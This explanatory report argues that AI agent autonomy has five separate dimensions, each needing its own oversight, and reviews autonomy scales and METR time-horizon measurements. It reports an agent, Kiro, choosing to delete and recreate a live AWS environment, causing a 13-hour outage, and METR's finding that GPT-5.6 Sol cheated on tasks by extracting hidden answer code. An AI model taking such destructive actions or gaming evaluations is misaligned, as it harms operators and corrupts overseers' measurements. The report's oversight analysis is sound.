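# The separate dimensions of AI agent autonomy and the oversight each one needs

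## What an AI agent is and how its autonomy is usually ranked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it take actions such as executing code, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent asked to fix a bug opens the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests and continues until the work appears finished. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are agents for programmers. Other agents analyse data, do research or handle email.

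An agent's autonomy is roughly how much it does without a person's involvement. Researchers, companies and standards bodies usually express it as one level on a scale from close supervision to full autonomy. That level has to cover how long the agent works, whether anyone can undo its actions, what it can access, how often someone checks it and who sets its goals. These vary from one agent to the next and call for different kinds of oversight.

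### The agent loop

Every run starts with a request from the user. The software around the model puts that request into a longer set of instructions, then sends it all to the model, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains. The model forms a plan and writes either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request to carry out an action through a tool. If it writes a tool call, the software executes it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The model uses the result to revise its plan and writes the next tool call. The loop ends when the model writes a reply instead.

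Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes a user asking Claude, Anthropic's model, for a "like" button. Claude reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns a version that should work. The user then tries the button and writes the next prompt. A job like that might need a handful of tool calls. Larger jobs need far more, and OpenAI warns that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn, possibly enough to fill the context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once.

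The model only produces text. To open a file or send an email, it must write a request that another program carries out. Programmers call this program the harness. *Components of A Coding Agent*, by the AI researcher Raschka, lists context, tools, prompts, stored state and control flow as the things it manages. Permissions are also handled outside the model. In Claude Code, according to a University of Maryland course page, the model proposes an action, the harness executes it, and a permission system that the user controls mediates between them. Anthropic's documentation says developers who build their own agents on the same loop can also set which tools the agent has and how much it may spend.

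Either half can change while the other stays the same. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) reports that the Codex harness does not depend on one particular model. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out that one model can make very different agents, depending on its tools and environment. So a statement about how autonomous "the model" is leaves out half of the system.

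The boundary between the model and the harness also matters to anyone who wants to restrain an agent. A prompt can tell the model not to delete files, but the model may not comply. A rule in the harness can block deletion even when the model requests it, provided no other tool offers a way around the rule.

Oversight is the ability to see, stop, correct or undo what an agent does. Activity logs show a person what the agent has done. A pause button or off-switch stops the agent, while an approval gate can stop a single action by holding it until someone allows it. A person can correct the agent by giving feedback or taking over the work, and a backup lets them undo a bad edit. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee the others. For example, someone who reads the log in the morning can see what the agent did overnight, but it is too late to stop it.

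### Levels of automation before AI agents

Engineers were ranking machines by level long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person and a computer could control an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms from a distance. Nobody could build a fully autonomous robot for that work at the time. Levels of automation were a way to get some of the benefit without one, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, explain. The list that most people now cite is a condensed version from 2000, which runs roughly as follows:

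1. The human makes every decision and takes every action, with no help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
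9. The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the human.

The early levels concern who finds and narrows the options. Levels 5 and 6 concern the human's chance to refuse, and a level 5 system has an approval gate. From level 7 upward, the machine acts without giving the human that chance, and the levels differ in what the human learns afterwards. The original table was longer, at three pages, and narrower in scope, because its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step".

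The other well-known scale, for driving, is SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering standards body first issued in 2014. Its six levels are no driving automation (level 0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full driving automation (5). A system's level depends on the roles that the human user, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle have in the driving. The major change comes at level 3, where the system takes over monitoring the road from the human, as SAE International's *Automated Driving* shows. At level 3 a person must still be ready to take control. Level 4 removes that need under specific conditions, and level 5 removes it everywhere.

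The standard assigns a level to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one car can have features at several levels. It also assigns roles according to what the designers intended. A driver who stops watching the road while using a level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver, even though nobody is now performing that role.

Researchers have since applied the format to AI agents. *Data Agents* (2026) ranks agents that work with databases and data files on six levels, modelled on SAE's, according to who is in charge of the task. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a method for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for internal use. It traces the history of such scales from Sheridan and Verplank through SAE, then adopts a five-level scale made for AI agents.

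### One request, five user roles

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed that five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form and carry out intentions. They name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The user is whoever made the request, which may be another AI agent.

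Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the developer's decision rather than an automatic result of the model's capability. Their running example therefore keeps the agent and the request the same throughout. The agent has a model that can operate a computer's screen, and it can browse the web, execute code and write documents. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

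A user acting as operator plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when asked, and offers code completions when the user plots data in a code editor. It acts only when the user calls on it or approves a suggestion.

As a collaborator, the user shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly, giving the agent the reading and summarising and keeping the hypotheses and data analysis. The two then work in parallel and put their findings into a shared document. When the agent hits a paywall, it notifies the user, who tells it to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's work at any moment, for example if it starts repeating the same search or inventing references.

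When the user is a consultant, the agent now leads and the user influences it by sending comments. In the example, the user objects that data analysis should wait until they have reviewed the research questions, so the agent removes that step and produces a new plan. It also asks which areas of the literature deserve a closer look and checks its references with the user. The user can pause the agent, ask for changes to earlier work and have it rerun steps, but may have no way to edit its output or take control.

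A user in the approver role is involved only when the agent meets an obstacle or wants to take a consequential action. Before the run starts, the user can specify what needs approval, such as any login screen. The agent shows its plan but does not ask for comments on it. It chooses its own sources and datasets, and asks the user for an access key when an analysis tool requires one. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool. Near the end, it proposes a casual, bullet-pointed format for the report and waits for approval, whereas it would ask a user in the consultant role an open question about what the report should look like.

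The observer requests a report and receives it finished, with code analysis and figures. In between, the agent revises its own plan as it meets obstacles. The observer can follow the activity logs, but their only control is an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think an agent like this might be justified if it works in a closed environment, or if a person's interventions would demonstrably make the result worse.

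As the level of autonomy rises, the user loses mainly the ability to correct the agent's work. An operator or collaborator can do the work directly, a consultant can comment on it, and an approver can mainly accept or reject it. An observer can still watch the agent but can intervene only by stopping it entirely. Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may run.

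### What the scales rank

Other scales for AI agents also have five or six levels, but they aren't interchangeable because they measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, distinguishes scales of the agent's task performance, the agent's role and the user's role. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, adapted from SAE's, is about task performance, meaning how much the system can do alone and how much it still needs its principal, the person or system that directs it. Morris and colleagues' scale, from a 2023 proposal for levels of artificial general intelligence, describes the AI's role.

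| Level | Task performance (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Agent's role (Morris and colleagues) | User's role (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One automated task | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Expert | Approver |
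| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Agent | Observer |

Comparing the scales by their labels is misleading in the middle rows, where "consultant" refers to different roles. For Morris and colleagues, it is level 2, and the consultant is the AI, which gives substantial help but only when a human calls on it. For Feng and colleagues, it is level 3, and the consultant is the human, who gives advice while the agent runs the project.

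The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has a four-step scale that Lassiter and Bent also class as user-centred: the human alone decides whether to act, the human must approve, the human can step in, or the human is absent. On Mirsky's scale, level 2 agents can carry out well-defined sub-tasks, while level 3 agents must also recognise when a situation exceeds their competence and hand over control. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its test agents at level 2 on that scale, although they could send email, run commands and manage files by themselves. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from inside a large company, has one five-level scale for what an agent is capable of and another for the autonomy the company allows it. The capability rating informs the permitted level but does not determine it.

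An agent's ranking can depend heavily on the scale used, as the research agent with the user as approver shows. Feng and colleagues place it at level 4. It fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 because it does most of the work but needs the user for critical decisions. It belongs at two different steps on the OECD's scale because it needs approval to log in but not to choose datasets. Mirsky's scale would require a test of whether the agent can recognize when a task is beyond its abilities, which can't be determined from its description.

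### Five dimensions of autonomy

An autonomy profile describes the same agent with five separate values in place of one level.

- Task horizon is the length of work an agent carries toward one goal, measured in steps, in running time or in the time a person would need. Renaming a photo takes an agent one step, while sorting and captioning ten years of family photos may take it thousands.
- Reversibility is whether someone can restore or compensate the effects of an action, who can do it and at what cost. You can delete a draft email, but you can only apologise for one that the recipient has already read.
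- Permission breadth is the range of tools, data, systems and credentials that an agent can in fact use. A travel assistant that can read your calendar has much less of it than one that also has your inbox and your credit card.
- Check-in frequency is how often a person, or a substitute such as another program, reviews the agent's work with the power to change its course. One assistant shows you each reply before it goes out, and another answers messages all day and gives you a summary in the evening.
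- Self-directed goal setting is the agent's choosing, extending or starting tasks beyond what the user asked for. You ask for a flight to Lisbon, and the agent books a hotel as well.

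## Why a single scale of autonomy misleads

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage in Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending. The following February, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from the same account, that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. A senior AWS employee said that in this outage and another one, engineers had let the agent "resolve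 an issue without intervention".

Amazon disputed the story in a public reply, blaming "misconfigured access controls" and pointing out that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a company statement that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

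The employee and Amazon use "autonomy" for different things. The employee's complaint is about check-ins, because an agent chose a drastic fix and nobody stepped in. Amazon's explanation is about permission breadth, because the engineer's role, and so the agent's, allowed more changes than it should have. Amazon's denial makes sense only if an agent's access is not part of its autonomy. Both explanations can be true, since either a narrower role or a second reviewer could have stopped the deletion. If the Financial Times account is right, reversibility also mattered, because an environment that someone could restore quickly would not have stayed down for 13 hours.

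Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems customers use. It had described the problem as one of access, but this fix also adds a check-in. The Decoder thinks the new safeguards cast doubt on Amazon's claim of user error, but they are weak evidence because peer review also catches human mistakes. Details of how the engineer had set Kiro up would be more useful. Amazon says Kiro asks before acting by default, but doesn't say whether the engineer had changed that setting or approved the deletion.

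Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The permissions would have let a person delete the environment too, but that doesn't tell us how likely a person would be to try it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts in its description, but its automatic classification has one field for the main cause of the risk, which is filled in as "AI".

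A similar argument broke out in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents about a series of outages originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss the outages. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in this case its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. One side was again discussing how the change was made, and the other how much it could affect. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that by December 2026 AWS was previewing separate identities for agents. A separate identity allows an agent to have fewer permissions than the engineer who runs it.

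### Why most profiles have no natural ranking

An autonomy profile records permissions and check-ins separately, but unlike a single scale, it cannot always rank two agents by autonomy.

Suppose each of the five dimensions has three levels, scored 0, 1 and 2, where 2 means the longest tasks, the least reversible actions, the widest permissions, the fewest check-ins or the most self-directed goals. Agent *p* is at least as autonomous as agent *q* if *p* scores at least as high on every dimension:

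*p* ≥ *q* if and only if *pᵢ* ≥ *qᵢ* for all five dimensions *i*.

Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

Suppose one agent reads server logs for three days, with no power to change them or send their contents anywhere, and another makes a single payment. Both score 1 on permission breadth, 1 on check-ins and 0 on goals. The log reader scores 2 on task horizon and 0 on irreversibility, while the payment agent scores 0 and 2. Each scores higher on one dimension, so the scores alone don't show that either agent is more autonomous overall or that the two are equal. With equal weights, both total 4. If task horizon counts double, the log reader leads by 6 to 4, and if irreversibility counts double instead, the payment agent leads by 6 to 4. The ranking depends on how someone weighs days of reading against a payment, which the scores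 don't determine.

The scores are also arbitrary, because they rank the levels without measuring how far apart they are. If the least reversible actions scored 5 instead of 2, the payment agent would rank first even with equal weights.

On paper, most pairs of autonomy profiles can't be ranked without deciding how much weight each dimension gets. Five dimensions with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 possible profiles, so a five-level scale has to put at least 49 of them in the same level. The 243 profiles form 29,403 pairs, and in only 7,533 of those, about 26%, does one profile match or exceed the other on every dimension. Ranking the other 74% requires weights. Equal weights still give very different profiles the same total. If the levels are scored 0, 1 and 2, 51 profiles add up to exactly 5, and none of them matches or exceeds another on every dimension.

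Those percentages weight every profile equally, but some profiles are more common than others among real agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile four real systems, using four properties instead of five: autonomy, efficacy (how far the system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go-playing program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
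| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Three of the six pairs have a clear order. Claude with tools matches or exceeds both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every property, and the Waymo car exceeds AlphaGo. The other three pairs have no clear order, because AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but lower on everything else, and the car scores below both language models only on generality. The table shows that such pairs exist among well-known systems, not just invented ones. But four systems are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and generality is not one of the five dimensions used here.

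Grouping agents into one level loses detail, which does no harm if they all need the same oversight, but the log reader and the payment agent need different kinds. The log reader needs a limit on time or spending, and someone to notice if it strays from its task. The payment agent needs an approval gate before the money leaves. If both were rated "level 3", developers couldn't tell from the rating which controls to build.

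*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent built on Kiro that investigates alarms for a team at Amazon. An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and 13 minutes and 35 seconds later the agent had put a diagnosis and a recommended next step on the ticket. The engineer on call read the result and made the decision. On a scale of user involvement, that investigation looks much like the December outage as the Financial Times described it, because in both cases the agent worked through a problem without a person stepping in. The scale doesn't show that 96.9% of the triage agent's tool calls only read data, or that the team can put approval gates on the rest.

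### Earlier attempts to split autonomy

Researchers began splitting the single scale into separate dimensions long before language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the source of the condensed ten-level list, but it also argued that one level per system was not enough. It distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, a medical system could collect and analyse test results by itself but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

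The four functions describe which parts of a task a machine takes over from a person. They do not distinguish deleting something from drafting something, because both count as "action implementation". They also do not reflect how long the task is, because an agent performs all four functions on every turn of its loop.

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes a scheme for robots and uncrewed vehicles with three axes: how complex the mission is, how complex the environment is, and how independent the system is of humans. The scheme came from 17 workshops run by the US standards agency NIST. The paper uses a washing machine to show why more than one axis is needed. The machine completes a wash cycle without human intervention, but that does not make it highly autonomous. The group that developed the scheme first called its central concept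 "levels of autonomy", then renamed it "contextual autonomous capability".

In ALFUS, the score for each of the three axes is a weighted average of several measurements. Huang and colleagues say the three scores could themselves be averaged into a single index, but call the result "probably an over-simplified index". They reserve the summary scores for stating requirements and for communication, and the detailed ones for building and testing.

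Two of the three axes measure difficulty, which is what a buyer of robots wants to know. But the oversight an agent needs depends at least as much on the consequences of its actions. For example, making a payment is an easy mission in a simple environment but may still need approval. The axes also overlap, because needing a human operator can make a mission more complex.

In 2012 a task force advising the US Department of Defense recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy. It had reviewed many department-funded studies of them and found the studies unhelpful to designers. It objected mainly that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It also observed that a system can be at several levels at once, for example when it navigates by itself while a human controls its sensors. The task force proposed instead examining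 a design from three angles: who in the chain of command does what, how that changes between phases of a mission, and which trade-offs the design makes. These angles apply to a whole human-machine team, so they don't produce a description of one agent that can be compared with another.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, lists as its first myth the idea that autonomy is one-dimensional. It separates self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A capable planetary rover that waits for every command is highly self-sufficient but has little self-directedness. Self-directedness itself covers both how long an agent runs without check-ins and whether it sets its own goals. These can vary separately, since an agent may run unwatched for a week and never leave its assigned task.

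*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) separates the human's relationship to the machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision it automates. A landmine shows why the type of decision needs its own dimension. Its mechanism is simple, but nobody supervises it once it is in the ground, and the decision it automates can kill. The type of decision is the closest match to reversibility in any of these older schemes, although it also covers how serious the decision is.

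More recently, Feng and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents. Their five user roles all concern autonomy, and they treat agency as something to adjust separately. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency because it can do almost nothing, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day, processing large numbers of calculations. An agent with many tools that keeps asking the user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Agency in this sense is close to permission breadth, and autonomy is close to the frequency of check-ins.

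Feng and colleagues define autonomy by what the developer designed, which is close to how Amazon uses the term. An agent that asks permission by default has the same designed autonomy even if a user turns off the permission requests. An autonomy profile has to describe the agent as someone runs it; otherwise it would not capture the December outage.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cover more of the five dimensions with their four properties, though under other names. They measure goal complexity partly by the length of the plan a task requires. Reversibility helps determine efficacy because it is one difference between simulated environments, which an operator can often reset, and physical ones. Agents that generate their own goals appear only at the top of the goal complexity scale.

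Efficacy combines two scales: the agent's power within an environment and how consequential that environment is. An agent with comprehensive control of a simulated world and an agent with limited powers in the physical world both get 3 for efficacy, although an operator can usually reset only the simulation. The shared score hides this difference, just as a single autonomy level hides differences between the dimensions it combines.

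Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, give the most mathematical version. They describe an agent by four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Epistemic autonomy is how far the agent's beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. It equals 1 minus the share of the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs would remove.
- Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside the set of actions its supervisor would approve.
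- Evaluative autonomy is the distance between what the agent and the supervisor value, as a fraction of the largest possible distance.
- Social autonomy is the number of messages that the agent starts by itself, divided by all its messages to other agents plus one. Eight such messages and one that a human ordered give 8/10, or 0.8.

Tibebu and Shemtaga combine the four dimensions into one number by multiplying each by a positive weight and adding the results, with the weights summing to 1. They don't specify the weights. Their main theorem holds for any choice of weights, and its threshold depends on the product of executive and epistemic autonomy rather than the weighted sum. It states that in a group where people and sufficiently autonomous agents influence each other in a loop, no method of assigning responsibility to individuals can meet four basic conditions. The four dimensions are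 sensible ones for studying responsibility, which depends on who knew what and who approved what, but they don't include how long the agent works or whether anyone can undo the result.

| Dimension used here | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Tibebu and Shemtaga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | No equivalent | Part of goal complexity | No equivalent |
| Reversibility | No equivalent | Part of efficacy | No equivalent |
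| Permission breadth | Agency | Part of efficacy | No equivalent |
| Check-in frequency | Autonomy | Autonomy | Executive autonomy, loosely |
| Self-directed goal setting | No equivalent | Top level of goal complexity | Evaluative autonomy, loosely |

Lists of autonomy dimensions vary, and none is uniquely correct. Permission breadth, for instance, could be split into reading and writing. A further split is worth making if it would change the oversight someone chooses. This report separates five dimensions because each needs a different remedy: a spending limit, a backup, a narrower role, a reviewer or a clear statement of the task's scope.

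Older research gives reason for caution about proposing a new set of dimensions. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human operators, agree with a critic of automation models that models of types and levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match practice. This criticism applies to schemes with several dimensions as much as to single scales. Counting profiles proves that a single level loses information, but not that people who have the full profile supervise their agents better.

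### The case for a single scale

Single scales have survived decades of such criticism, and they have advantages. People can remember and repeat one number, while a manager deciding whether to buy an agent may never read five values with notes on the units. Scales also make it easier to write rules. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* gives this as a reason for having them, since regulators might apply different rules to systems at different levels.

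Supporters can also argue that the dimensions tend to rise together, so one number captures most of what matters. This argument appeals even to Osmani (2026), who separates two dimensions in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. Osmani criticises Steve Yegge's popular ladder for programmers because it mixes up how far one agent may go alone with how well a person can coordinate many agents, and gives these two questions separate axes, agency and orchestration. Osmani then combines the axes into one ladder with six levels, from suggestions up to a manager agent that hands out work to others, arguing that orchestration only comes in near the top, so most people climb both axes in sequence.

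Osmani's ladder may describe how programmers learn to use agents, but it works less well as a guide to oversight. Osmani writes that refactoring a payment engine can justify more autonomy than automating documentation if the payment engine has strong tests and a clean way to roll back changes, while the documentation has no agreed version of the truth to check against. Osmani also puts several agents reading in parallel at level 4, far above one supervised agent that edits files, even though the reading agents change nothing. To decide what is safe, Osmani has to consider risk and reversibility, which the ladder doesn't measure.

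Careful teams often deliberately pair more autonomy on one dimension with less on another to limit risk. Amazon's triage agent can investigate without a person because nearly everything it does is reading. Someone who wants an agent to run overnight may put it in a sandbox first, and someone who gives an agent a credit card may insist on approving each purchase. A single scale relies on the dimensions rising together, so it is most accurate for agents whose risks nobody has managed in this way.

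A single scale has worked best for driving, perhaps because cars are so alike. Every car on SAE International's scale is the same kind of machine doing the same kind of task on public roads, and collisions can't be undone. Since these factors are more or less fixed, the main difference left to rank is who watches the road. AI agents vary in what kind of system they are, what they do, where they act and whether their mistakes can be undone.

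Rules do not need an overall level of autonomy. "Every change to production needs a second person's approval" is a rule about check-ins for one kind of access, and it is essentially what AWS adopted after the outage. A rule based on levels might have failed to address the problem. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so a company that permitted only agents with a human approver could have approved Kiro and still had an engineer with too broad a role.

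One could also avoid choosing weights by giving each agent the level of its highest score, since one dangerous dimension is enough. This is cautious but barely distinguishes between agents. If each of the five dimensions is scored 0, 1 or 2, only 2⁵ = 32 of the 243 possible profiles contain no 2. The other 211 would all land in the top level, where the log reader would need the same oversight as an agent with unlimited access to a company's bank account.

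A single number is still better for communication. ALFUS offers a reasonable compromise, with summary scores for conversation and detailed scores for the people who build or test the system. The summary becomes a problem when people pass it on without the detailed scores.

### Whether the five are properties of the agent

A more philosophical objection is that the five dimensions are different kinds of things. Check-in frequency is itself oversight, not a feature of the agent. Reversibility is a property of actions, and it also depends on whether somebody kept a backup. Permission breadth is a setting in the harness. Perhaps only self-directed goal setting describes how the agent itself behaves.

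An autonomy profile describes a deployment, meaning a model together with its harness, its permissions, the systems around it and the people in charge of it. Autonomy is not a property of the model alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that greater autonomy always means less frequent or weaker outside direction.

Reversibility is a property of actions, so scoring an agent on it requires a rule. A cautious rule scores the agent by the least reversible action it can take without approval. An agent that can delete a live environment without approval then scores badly even if it has never deleted anything. Under this rule, changing one dimension can affect another. Removing the agent's permission to delete, or requiring approval for deletion, also improves its reversibility score. Each of the five dimensions can still be assessed separately, even though changing one may change others.

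The point about check-ins is harder to answer because it could make the argument circular. If few check-ins make an agent more autonomous, and more autonomous agents need more oversight, then an agent needs check-ins because it lacks them. To avoid this, an overseer can use the other four dimensions to judge how much could go wrong before the next check-in, then adjust the check-in frequency in response. One review a day may be enough for a read-only agent, but it is not enough for an agent that can delete live systems.

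The profile includes check-ins as a dimension of autonomy, even though they are also a control. Moving them to a separate list of controls would leave a tidier set of four dimensions, but permission breadth would then have to move too, since a sandbox or a narrower role is as much a control as a reviewer is. The change would also conflict with how most people use the word "autonomy", because an agent that stops after every step to ask its user would count as just as autonomous as one that never asks.

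## How long an agent works toward one goal

Steps, running time and the time a person would need can give very different measures of an agent's task horizon. An agent that starts an overnight calculation and checks it hourly may run for eight hours but take about eight steps, and a person could do the same with a few minutes of attention. An agent that captions ten thousand photos takes thousands of steps, but each caption is a small, mostly independent job.

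The number of steps an agent takes shows how many chances it has had to make a mistake. Its running time shows how much can happen before anyone looks. The time a person would need to do the same work is a rough guide to how hard the work is and how long somebody would take to redo it.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurements are in human time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "50% time horizon" for many of the models it tests. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean twelve hours of unattended work. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. METR also wouldn't count the photo captions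 as a long task, because many people could share the work. Similarly, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The time horizon measures ability, whereas the task horizon in an autonomy profile is the length of work that someone actually gives the agent. A very capable model that people use only for five-minute requests has a short task horizon. Some researchers use "autonomy" to mean ability. For example, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as the frontier of an agent's performance on tasks of increasing complexity.

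METR starts with self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve for the probability of success *P* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

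*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *t*))

*a* and *b* are the values that best fit the agent's results, and a larger *b* means success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. The probability of success is one half when *a* = *b* ln *t*, so the 50% horizon is e^(*a*/*b*). Dividing this horizon by 4^(1/*b*) gives the 80% horizon. If *b* is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 20% horizon of 48 hours.

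The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. Getting better at very hard tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower an agent's 80% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations.

A 50% horizon reflects average success across tasks, and an agent's reliability can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks shorter than the horizon aren't necessarily safe to hand over either. METR points out that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. It can't estimate a 99% horizon because that would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

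The figures also apply mainly to software. In a follow-up, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon for software tasks corresponds to about 7 to 18 minutes for screen tasks.

### Why the newest estimates are unstable

METR's recent estimates have very wide margins of error. The first two rows below come from METR's release of its Time Horizon 1.1 task suite. The third comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by METR researcher Cotra (2026), and the last three come from METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

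| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

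METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Its suite has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and estimated the other 26. The Decoder reports that only five tasks are 16 hours or longer. To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Once a model passes most of the suite, the result depends on a handful of long tasks. With five tasks, one changed result moves the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

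The problem appeared earlier, on shorter tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the model's failure on every task between two and four hours long, which pulled the fitted curve down.

The treatment of cheating made even more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's examples of cheating include extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally marks such runs as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval rises to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

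METR updated its time horizon chart in November 2026. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

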